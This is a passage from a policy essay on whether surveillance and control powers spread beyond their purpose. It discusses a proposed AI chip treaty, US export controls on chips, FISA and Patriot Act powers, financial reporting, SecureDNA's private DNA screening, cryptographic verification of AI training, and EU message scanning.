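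The chip limit therefore depends on stopping the research. The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on more efficient AI chips, and research into training across scattered computers. Without the last restriction, 200 people with 15 chips each might together manage the 2,900-chip run while each stayed under the limit. Pooling the chips would still break the treaty, but inspectors would have trouble noticing it.

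Nobody would be allowed to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Governments would track where people who used to do that research now work and would interview them, and American and Chinese auditors could work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They argue that if the research continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They aren't sure that anybody could monitor those computers, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". In effect, they would accept close monitoring of one profession to avoid monitoring everybody.

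Critics of AI licensing expect the monitoring to spread anyway. Jeremy Howard, a software entrepreneur, argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, and would concentrate power. The falling computing requirement supports this criticism, because regulators would have to monitor more computers as dangerous models took less computing to build. Scher and colleagues agree about where that trend leads, and disagree with such critics largely about whether a research ban could stop it.

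Inspectors would find it hard to keep enforcing such a ban for decades. An idea has no heat or power signature, and a researcher could test one on a legal set of chips. The number of people with the skills may grow, and inspectors cannot interview an AI system that does research by itself as they would an employee. American law has a precedent, a rule that makes certain nuclear information secret even if a private citizen works it out. The government tried to enforce that rule against a magazine in 1979 but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech.

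The draft also makes its restrictions easy to tighten. Its technical body could lower the limit of 16 chips, perhaps to eight, or redefine which research is restricted. In an emergency, the body's director could make such changes alone, but they would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep them. This expiry is a safeguard, but it would do little to reassure anyone who distrusts both governments.

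Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse centralised chips and lists of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This comparison is persuasive for readers who expect somebody to build a controllable superintelligence soon. For anyone who doesn't, the treaty's powers are a definite drawback, while the danger they would prevent is speculative.

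### Export controls as a trial

No treaty of this kind exists, but the United States already tries to keep its best AI chips out of China. These controls are meant to limit a rival, and enforcing them mostly requires knowing where chips are and who uses them, which is easier than knowing what they compute. Even so, enforcement has been poor. Transformer reports that smugglers typically import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company, relabel them and send them on, sometimes 10,000 at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, has very limited resources. In March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China.

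More information doesn't help if officials fail to act on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling. Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. By May 2026, it had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Watching more people would not have changed how the department handled the Megaspeed case or its decision to approve the sales.

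The main proposal for better tracking is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 doesn't require location signals. The Commerce Department could choose periodic audits instead, and would have up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an audit they expected. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

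The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

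The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the act and two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December 2026, but Congress had not yet settled the final text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate of AI safety rules put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. A separate bill, which the Senate passed earlier in the year, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

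The executive branch has moved faster. Chinese companies could get around the export ban by renting chips in other countries, so on 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters will need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The limit applies to linked data centres as well as single ones, and operators have to find out who owns or controls their customers. At the speed in the earlier example, 750 chips would need a little over a year for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Two years of threefold annual progress would cut that to about six weeks, so this limit too will become less effective unless officials lower it.

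Nvidia will require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install software that verifies each chip's identity and location for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections. The company has reportedly also set foreign cloud providers a threshold of 51 per cent for revenue from outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.

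American controls on chip sales now cover where the chips are, who rents them and how the company renting them out earns its money. The controls are becoming more intrusive, and each step was made in response to a real way around the previous one. They still concern companies that deal in large amounts of AI computing, and there is no sign yet that officials have used the records for unrelated purposes. But the location data would be commercially valuable to Nvidia, which sells chips to competing cloud companies and would know where each keeps its machines.

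## What happened to surveillance powers granted against terrorism and drug money

American controls on AI chips are only a few years old, so officials have had little time to find other uses for the records. Governments have held special powers against terrorism and drug money for decades and publish yearly figures on many of them. Those figures are a better test of the claim that surveillance powers widen, as long as one compares later uses with what each law originally allowed, not just with what its supporters said it was for.

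### Searches the owner hears about later

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021), section 213 lets officers with a warrant search a property in secret and tell the owner 30 days later. The secrecy is meant to keep suspects from fleeing or destroying evidence.

Agents used the power 47 times between 2001 and 2003, according to Mother Jones' *PATRIOT Act Warrants Used More For Drugs Than For Terrorism* (2014). Most of the later figures in the table come from the official reports, via Reason's *'Sneak and Peek' Warrants Intended for Terrorism Mostly Used in Drug Cases*.

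| Fiscal year | Requests | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 (76%) | 37 (0.9%) |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 5,093 (75%) | 31 (0.5%) |
| 2012 | 10,183 | – | 58 (0.6%) |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 (84%) | 51 (0.5%) |

Drug cases account for almost nine-tenths of the growth between 2010 and 2013, and they still make up most requests. U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* lists 16,987 requests for new warrants, of which 72 per cent concerned drugs, 6 per cent fraud and 5 per cent weapons. The summary gives no figure for terrorism, but its share can't be more than 5 per cent because it isn't among the top three categories.

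Courts also received 9,328 requests to extend earlier warrants in 2023. The older totals appear to include extensions, so the 2013 total of 11,129 is best compared with a 2023 total of about 26,300, which also includes them. But new warrants may have peaked. There were 18,106 requests in fiscal 2019, according to U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2019*, and courts issued close to 20,000 warrants the following year.

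Section 213 covered every federal offence from the start, according to a statement quoted in Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing*, so the drug cases are not the clear example of spillover they appear to be. Some courts had allowed such searches before 2001. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argues that the section turned a fairly rare practice into standard procedure, and the numbers support that, but its legal scope never widened. Supporters talked about terrorism, but anyone who read the text could have predicted its use in drug cases.

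### Everyone's telephone records

Section 215 of the same act let the FBI ask a court for business records that were relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such requests in secret, accepted that nearly all American telephone records were relevant because terrorists' calls would be among them. Phone companies then sent the National Security Agency (NSA) daily lists of who called whom, when and for how long, but not of what they said. The public learned of this in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders.

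The NSA was supposed to search the telephone records only for terrorism, and in 2012 it started from fewer than 300 numbers. But analysts could follow the calls outward for three steps. If each person had called 40 others and no two lists overlapped, one suspicious number would lead to about 65,600 people. Deepening took the control from targeted to population-wide monitoring. The purpose stayed the same, but a power to obtain particular records became a way to collect nearly everyone's, with no public debate.

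The government then gave the power up in stages. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported finding no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorised the programme. A month later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could still demand the records of particular numbers and their contacts, and this smaller programme collected more than 500 million records in 2017 from about 40 targets. After the NSA received records it had no right to because of technical faults, it deleted three years of records and stopped the programme in early 2019. Section 215 expired in March 2020.

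An older and narrower power to demand business records remains. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) says that the number of unique identifiers in the data collected under this power rose from 63,260 in 2024 to 268,369 in 2025. That is still far short of collecting everyone's call records. The end of bulk collection is evidence that a government can give up population-wide monitoring, although it took a leak to start the process and the programme had achieved little.

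### Looking for Americans in foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. If a target in Karachi exchanges emails with an American in Chicago, the agencies get the American's messages too. Officials can later search the collected communications for that American by name or email address.

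Congress enacted Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008 to make it easier to monitor suspected foreign terrorists, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The need for FISA Section 702 reform is greater than ever*. The law's text was broader than that purpose, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has also approved collecting intelligence on foreign governments and weapons proliferation.

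In April 2024 Congress added international drug trafficking to the legal definition of foreign intelligence. According to ODNI, the surveillance court refused the first application in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's procedures didn't spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. The agencies amended the procedures, and the court approved the new use that April. A power associated with terrorism thus acquired an unrelated purpose, but this was hardly the unnoticed spillover that Koops has in mind, since it required a public vote and court approval.

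Collection has also grown, from 268,590 targets in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025 by ODNI's estimate. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, testified to Congress that the 2024 law greatly widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

The FBI's searches for Americans in section 702 data, by contrast, have fallen. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, reports 119,383 searches in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Much of the fall came before any new law. In 2021 the FBI changed its software, which had included section 702 data in searches automatically, so that staff had to choose to include it. A 2024 law then banned most searches meant only to find evidence of an ordinary crime. One exception allows searches for material that prosecutors may have to disclose in court, and these rose from 113 to 1,081 in 2025.

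Campaigners often quote a much larger number, 278,000, but disagree about what it counts. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) gives it as all the searches the FBI ran in a single year. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* (Locke Step) correctly describes it as a count of improper searches. The number comes from a surveillance court opinion about searches that broke the rules, issued in April 2022 and unsealed in May 2023. It also doesn't match the total number of searches in either year, which was about 3 million for the year to November 2021 and 119,383 for the year after. News reports at the time disagreed about the period the 278,000 covered, from little more than a year to several years, so it is unreliable as an annual rate.

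An analyst can search for thousands of names at once, so the 278,000 improper searches were not 278,000 separate decisions. One batch covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and government reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify the search. Other improper searches looked for people arrested at the George Floyd protests and for suspects in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. These searches are good evidence that officials used foreign intelligence for domestic purposes that the rules did not allow.

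The recent figures may also be too low. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece, describes press reports about an unpublished ruling of March 2026. The surveillance court reportedly criticised agencies for using filter tools to pick out Americans' messages without logging this as a search. If so, auditors never reviewed those searches, and the official counts leave them out. The government missed a legal deadline in September to release the ruling, which was still secret in early December. Until it is released, the fall from 119,383 to 7,413 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

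Reformers want agencies to get a warrant before they search intelligence databases for information about Americans. CSIS's *Section 702*, which defends the current practice, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax office. In February 2025 a federal court in New York became the first to find that a warrant was necessary, and the case is now on appeal (Congressional Research Service 2026). If CSIS is right about the law, only statutes and internal rules, not the Constitution, limit the reuse of a record collected for another purpose.

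### A law that expired and a programme that didn't

Section 702 has always had an expiry date. Congress renewed it for two years in 2024 and later extended it to 12 June 2026. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April to renew the section until 2029 as part of an unrelated bill, and that the Senate rejected a motion to take up the bill on 5 June, 47 to 52. According to Locke Step, the House then rejected a three-week extension, 198 to 218.

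Section 702 lapsed on schedule, mainly because of a dispute over who would run the programme. President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to extend the power while he was in line for the job, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Some Republicans voted against the bill because it had no warrant requirement.

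Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force stay valid until they expire, and companies still have to obey them. In March the court had approved another year of collection, so the programme can run until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

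The fight resumed after the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew the power before the new Congress meets in January, because he expects that Congress to pass "a very different 702". He told Wired he had seen no evidence of abuse under the current administration. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) points out that in 2025 the FBI closed an office that monitored such abuses. Ron Wyden, a senator who has long wanted a warrant requirement, said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform.

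Supporters hope to attach the renewal of FISA Section 702 to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. More than two dozen civil-liberties groups object that this would prevent a separate vote on warrants. Negotiators had not settled the question as of 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and were still working on the defence bill in early December.

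So far the surveillance has continued, even though legislators refused to renew a major power. Anyone who believes such powers are never given up would not have expected that refusal. But most of the legislators were not rejecting the power itself, and the agencies lost almost nothing. Under the transition rule, a lapse has little effect for nine months, and the programme stays in place for anyone who wants to restore the law.

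March 2027 will be a better test, because without a new law the government would then need an individual order for each target under the older part of FISA. That part covered only 606 targets in 2025. The president might still try to fill the gap with an executive order, which two senior Republican senators asked the administration in June to prepare if necessary.

### School places and street searches in Britain

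British ministers defended the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) largely by citing terrorism and serious crime. The act also let local councils secretly follow and film people to prevent any crime or disorder. In 2008 Poole council watched a family for about three weeks to find out whether they lived in the catchment area of the school they had applied to. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the operation was unlawful. The campaign group Big Brother Watch used freedom-of-information requests to count 8,575 council operations over two years, some of them against dog fouling and illegal dumping.

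Parliament kept the act but ended most of these uses. Since November 2012 a council has needed a magistrate's approval, and it can use this kind of surveillance only for offences that carry at least six months in prison or for sales of alcohol and tobacco to children. As with section 213 in America, the petty uses came from the law's broad original wording, but Parliament, unlike Congress, eventually narrowed it.

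Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let police search anyone in a designated area for terrorist equipment, without suspecting them of anything. Senior officers could designate an area for up to 28 days, with the Home Secretary's approval, and then renew the designation. They did this continuously for the whole of London from 2001, and for years the public didn't know. Police used the power to search photographers and people going to demonstrations. In the year to March 2010, they carried out 101,248 searches in Great Britain and made about 500 arrests, none of them for terrorism.

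Two people police had stopped near a London arms fair in 2003 took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled in January 2010 that the power violated their right to privacy, and that July the government suspended searches of pedestrians without suspicion. The replacement power requires a senior officer to suspect that an attack will take place, and limits searches to the area and time necessary. Police first used it in September 2017, after a bomb partly exploded on a train at Parsons Green, and searched 128 people. Police have other stop-and-search powers, so they may have searched some people under a different law instead. Even so, the fall from about 100,000 searches a year to 128 in the replacement's first seven years is large and lasting.

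### From drug money to weapons proliferation

Financial monitoring is the closest existing model for the proposed checks on buyers of DNA and AI computing, since it requires private firms to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Its international rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989. The FATF writes standards that governments turn into law. It has no police and keeps no database of transactions, but it publicly names countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them.

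| Year | What the FATF's standards covered |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Laundering of drug money |
| 1996 | Laundering the proceeds of other serious crimes |
| 2001 | Financing of terrorism |
| 2012 | Financing of the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and laundering linked to tax crimes |

Governments at first gave the FATF a limited life and renewed it several times. In 2019 they made its mandate open-ended.

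This is the clearest case of spillover among these powers, and each step had a sensible reason. A cashier who sees a bag of banknotes cannot tell whether they come from heroin or extortion, so a duty that covered only drug money made little sense. Once banks had staff and software to check every customer, it cost governments very little to ask them to look for terrorists too. The FATF adopted every change openly, but a critic can fairly add that no legislature in 1990 voted on the system that exists now.

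The number of reports has grown enormously. American banks filed about 81,000 suspicious activity reports in 1997, the first full year of the current system. In fiscal 2023 the Treasury received 4.6 million from banks and other businesses, along with 20.8 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000. Part of the rise came from new duties on casinos, money-transfer firms and stockbrokers. Inflation also contributed. The $10,000 limit dates from the early 1970s, when that sum bought more than $70,000 does today. Because the government left the limit unchanged for half a century, the rule came to cover transactions of smaller and smaller real value without anyone voting to widen it.

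Evidence of what suspicious activity reports achieve is mixed. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed its members in 2018 and found that police or other agencies followed up a median of about 4 per cent of the reports. That understates their use, because investigators can search the Treasury's database without contacting the bank. Criminal investigators at the US tax service say the database holds a filing related to the main suspect in more than 80 per cent of the cases they recommend for prosecution. But that figure includes routine filings, such as reports of large cash transactions, which are so common that many suspects would have one even if it had played no part in the case. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities further investigated about 10 per cent of reports and confiscated about 1 per cent of criminal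 proceeds.

A low yield is not enough to end a monitoring power, since the NSA's collection of telephone records shrank but most financial reporting did not. The exception was a 2021 American law that required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. Officials expected it to cover more than 30 million firms, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every American company and kept the requirement only for certain foreign ones, perhaps 12,000. Business groups had fought the rule in court, which fits Jacobs and Weaver's account of policies that undermine themselves. Bank customers have no similar chance to fight suspicious activity reports, because banks are forbidden to tell customers about them.

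### Controls that shrank or kept to their purpose

FISA, the law that contains section 702, began as a restriction on surveillance. In the mid-1970s, a Senate committee under Frank Church found that American intelligence agencies had spied on civil-rights leaders and anti-war groups, and that the NSA had for decades received copies of international telegrams. Presidents had also claimed the right to order national-security wiretaps without a judge's approval. Congress passed FISA in 1978 to require a court order for such wiretaps, along with good reason to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

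That part of the act still operates on a small scale. ODNI counted 759 targets in 2023 and 606 in 2025, of whom 49 were Americans. After September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass the act, and in 2007 and 2008 Congress legalised much of what the agency was doing, which led to Section 702. The original restriction had held for 23 years and remained in law, but most of the surveillance moved to a different legal basis.

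Europe's data-retention directive has a similar history. The EU adopted it in 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London, and required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's connections and locations for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice annulled it in April 2014, partly because it covered people with no link to serious crime. No EU-wide duty has replaced it, so the powers did shrink, but several governments kept or rewrote their national laws. In 2020 the court allowed governments to order general retention for a limited time when facing a serious threat to national security. In 2024 it allowed states, under strict conditions, to use stored internet addresses to identify people who share pirated films and music.

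The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has gained powers since it began work in 1997, but its purpose has not changed. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of all stockpiles declared by member states, which was completed in 2023, and they check that ordinary chemical plants are not making weapons. In 2018 member states gave the organisation the power to say who had carried out a chemical attack, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents to its lists after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England. There is no well-known case of drug squads or tax offices using its industrial data, although a list of who makes which chemicals might interest both.

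Member states can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has. The OPCW's restraint may therefore partly reflect governments' reluctance to use even the powers it has. Like the OPCW, the IAEA has stayed within its field, even as it deepened its inspections through the Additional Protocol.

### What separates the controls that spread

The bias towards famous cases probably exaggerates both how much these powers widened and how much they narrowed, because a scandal draws attention to a power and also creates pressure to cut it back. Quieter powers leave little to write about. For example, Congress created a "lone wolf" power in 2004 to monitor foreign terrorists who had no link to any group. The government never used it, and it expired with section 215 in 2020 almost unnoticed.

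Official figures add another bias because they omit secret programmes and unlogged searches, which enter the comparison only if somebody leaks them. Delayed-notice searches can be counted only because a 2005 law required the courts to publish the figures, as U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report* explains. The record can therefore suggest what to look for, but it cannot show the rate at which controls widen.

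| Control | Use of its records to other agencies | Do the people affected know? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports | High | No | New purposes, many more reports |
| Section 702 | High | Seldom | New purpose, more targets, fewer recorded searches for Americans |
| Bulk telephone records | High | Only after the 2013 leak | Ended |
| Section 44 searches | Low | At once | Suspended, then replaced with a narrower power |
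| Chemical inspections | Low | At once | Same purpose, deeper inspection |

Financial reporting and section 702, the two controls that clearly gained new purposes, both produce many records about what identifiable people do. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but this fits the prediction that controls that produce such records gain new purposes more often than controls that only count materials.

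Whether people know they have been watched seems to matter more to whether a power is later cut back. The pedestrians in London knew the police had searched them, and the family in Poole found out what the council had done, so they could sue. Telephone customers could do little until Snowden's leak gave them evidence to take to court. Bank customers may never learn that their bank has reported them. Chemical companies and their governments see the inspectors arrive, and those governments sit on the body that decides what inspectors may do.

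The original wording also affects how far a surveillance power can spread. Section 213 and RIPA could be used against drug dealers and parents seeking a school place without amendment. But the chemical weapons treaty covers only one kind of weapon, so governments would have to renegotiate it before inspectors could search for cocaine.

By these measures, counting AI chips in a warehouse resembles a chemical inspection, while keeping a file on everyone who rents them resembles a bank's customer records. Many proposals for controlling AI include both, so the record-keeping could spread even if the counting stayed narrow.

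## Whether a broad monitoring system can be held to one purpose

A bank's customer records contain much more than evidence of money laundering, so other agencies want them too. A possible middle course is to check very widely, but with a system that reveals only violations in the controlled field. An airport sniffer dog, for example, checks every bag, but its handler learns only whether the bag smells of explosives, while an X-ray operator also sees the owner's medicines and books.

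*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog as an example of structured transparency. A system is structured in this way to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed beforehand, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. Such rules are hard to enforce with ordinary records. Anyone who receives a copy of a file can reuse it, and a driver who shows her licence to prove her age also reveals her address. An auditor who checks for misuse also sees everything. Trask and his colleagues accept that nobody can fully solve the copying problem, but they argue that cryptography can prove one fact without revealing the rest and let auditors test records they cannot read.

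Ben Garfinkel, one of the co-authors, made a broader case for optimism about privacy in a separate essay. He argued that modern life had given people more privacy from neighbours and relatives but less from governments and companies, and that better technology could restore some of what they had lost.

Bostrom hopes for something similar on a much larger scale. Officials would see only the details they legitimately needed, with the rest blacked out, and the system would be "somewhat resistant to being subverted to alternative uses". He thinks there might be no fundamental barrier to this, but leaves open how likely success is.

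### Checking a DNA order without reading it

DNA companies face a smaller version of the problem. A customer's order may be a trade secret, and publishing the full list of hazards would help an attacker evade screening. SecureDNA, a free screening system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, compares orders with the list while keeping both secret. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*.

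The company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long. It could then hash each piece, using a one-way calculation that always turns the same piece into the same code, and compare the codes with those from a list of known hazards. But because the pieces are short, someone could hash huge numbers of possible pieces and use the results to decode both the order and the list.

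SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key that neither the company nor the keeper of the list holds. Separate key servers apply it without access to the DNA sequence. Suppose a piece of DNA corresponds to the number 7. The company multiplies it by a random number, 5, and sends 35 to the key server. The server multiplies that by its secret key, 11, and returns 385. The company divides by 5 and gets 77, the coded form of the piece, and the server never receives the 7. The company could easily work out the 11 if the system used ordinary multiplication, so the real system uses an operation that is practically impossible to reverse.

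The company then sends 77 to a database of hazards coded with the same key. If 77 is in the database, the order contains a piece of something dangerous. If it isn't, whoever runs the database learns little except the length of the order. The company gets back "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated receipt proving it ran the check.

A thief with the key could decode both sides, so the designers split the key among several servers. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can do the calculation together, but no server ever holds the whole key. The servers also change their shares of the key regularly, so a thief would have to break into three servers before the next change.

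Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders. It would have refused about 0.4 per cent of the sequences, and every refused sequence was closely related to the hazard it matched. Many orders for such sequences come from laboratories with good reasons to want them. A biosafety officer can give a laboratory a digital pass for the organisms it is allowed to study, so an innocent scientist deals with a biosafety office rather than the police. Each use of the pass notifies the officer and the head of the laboratory.

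In an outside review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found that the database and key servers never confirmed who was contacting them. An attacker with help from a corrupted server could therefore have evaded the query limits that protect the hazard list. The reviewers did not break the cryptography, and a later version of the system fixed the flaw. The designers told the reviewers that they also watch for unusual behaviour, but that defence relies partly on code the reviewers haven't seen.

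### Proving what a data centre computed

An AI developer may want to prove that it has obeyed a limit on training without showing a rival its code or data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a way to do this. While the computation runs, the hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes tied to the data that don't reveal them. If the developer later altered the data, they would no longer match the codes.

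Later, the developer brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Computers there check the data against the codes and run a test, such as one for forbidden material in the training data. Only the result leaves the building. The method covers only computers the inspectors already know about, so they still need other ways to find hidden ones.

Parts of this already exist. Some recent Nvidia chips support "confidential computing", which keeps data secret while a program processes it. The non-profit OpenMined used related methods in a demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, in which the participants inspected a program together and then ran it on data they kept private from each other. Harack, who helped write the report that proposed the neutral data centre, thinks this approach is ready for wide use with commercial models. He would not trust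 it with state secrets if the United States or China were trying hard to break it, and he expects a fuller system to take a few years of research and engineering. Nobody has yet tried a neutral data centre between rival states.

He considers it an advantage that both sides can inspect the test program, since nobody can inspect what a human visitor remembers, though he wants to keep parts of some tests secret. A test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and developers who have seen a test can train a model to pass it. But a developer who can't read the whole test has to trust that it measures only what both sides agreed to.

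Restricting answers to yes or no limits how much each one reveals, but the answers can be combined. Each can halve the number of remaining possibilities, so 33 well-chosen questions could identify one person among 8 billion. The rules therefore have to limit the number and content of the questions too.

### Who controls the list

Cryptography can enforce a rule about information, but somebody has to choose the rule. Trask and colleagues give the example of a malicious company that analyses people's online activity in perfectly encrypted form and uses the results to manipulate them. They write that one must ask "ideal for whom" when a designer calls a flow of information ideal.

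In SecureDNA, scientists could add a newly discovered threat without telling the people who run the database, and the designers intended that nobody would need to know the whole list. This keeps dangerous knowledge from spreading but makes the list harder to audit. If someone secretly added a competitor's harmless gene, the competitor might see only an unexplained refusal. In 2024, however, every hazard on the list was public, so customers could see what their order had matched. The key is split among several servers, but Sherman and colleagues point out that one foundation creates it, issues the certificates and releases the software updates.

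Stored records would make it easier to repurpose a monitoring system. Baum and colleagues suggest keeping coded copies of past orders, with trusted parties holding the old keys, so that investigators could trace the source of an engineered pathogen after a disaster. This might also deter an attacker who expected to be traced. But a future government that obtained the keys could search years of orders for other purposes.

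Even so, a new list could only make SecureDNA screen for different DNA, not for political leaflets. Software that checks photographs or text is much easier to redirect to other purposes.

### Scanning messages on people's own phones

With end-to-end encryption, the company carrying a message cannot read it. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking the content on the phone before encryption. In 2021 Apple announced a version that would check photographs being uploaded to its online storage against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. The list would include only images supplied by child-safety groups under at least two different governments, and Apple's staff would look at an account only after about 30 matches. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

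In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues accept that little or no information would leave a user's phone unless scanning software found a match. They still argue that scanning creates serious security and privacy risks for all of society and would be of doubtful help to the police, because it can fail and people can evade or abuse it. Two senior British intelligence officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, replied in 2022 that they saw no reason why such scanning couldn't be done safely in many situations. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection group, says that matching known images is effective, protects privacy and is already in use, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

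The foundation's defence is good as long as the list contains only known abuse images, since the software then reveals almost nothing about anyone else. It doesn't answer the worry that a government could order Apple to add other pictures. Apple's requirement of two sources would make that harder, but under enough pressure Apple could remove it in an update.

Matching known images is also more precise than searching for uncatalogued ones or for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Those searches rely on guesses, and a wrong guess about a private message can lead to a report to the authorities. A wrong match in a DNA order usually just delays the order.

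In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan messages, even on encrypted services. Mondaq's *Chat Control* lists the safeguards, which included approval by an independent authority and a limit of 24 months on each order, or 12 months for orders to detect grooming. Governments couldn't agree, and in October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired their talks, suggested dropping compulsory scanning and making the existing voluntary scanning permanent.

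Negotiations on a permanent law were continuing in early December 2026. At least nine governments want to let companies search for grooming and for both known and new images of child sexual abuse. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to specific people and require a judge's approval. Rudl (2026) says in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Commission and the governments do not accept this demand.

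Negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out. But according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, a document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which now chairs the governments' talks, has proposed removing the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit scanning on phones. More than 600 scientists from 34 countries have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. The next negotiating session is due on 8 December.

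### Judges, key-holders and purpose rules

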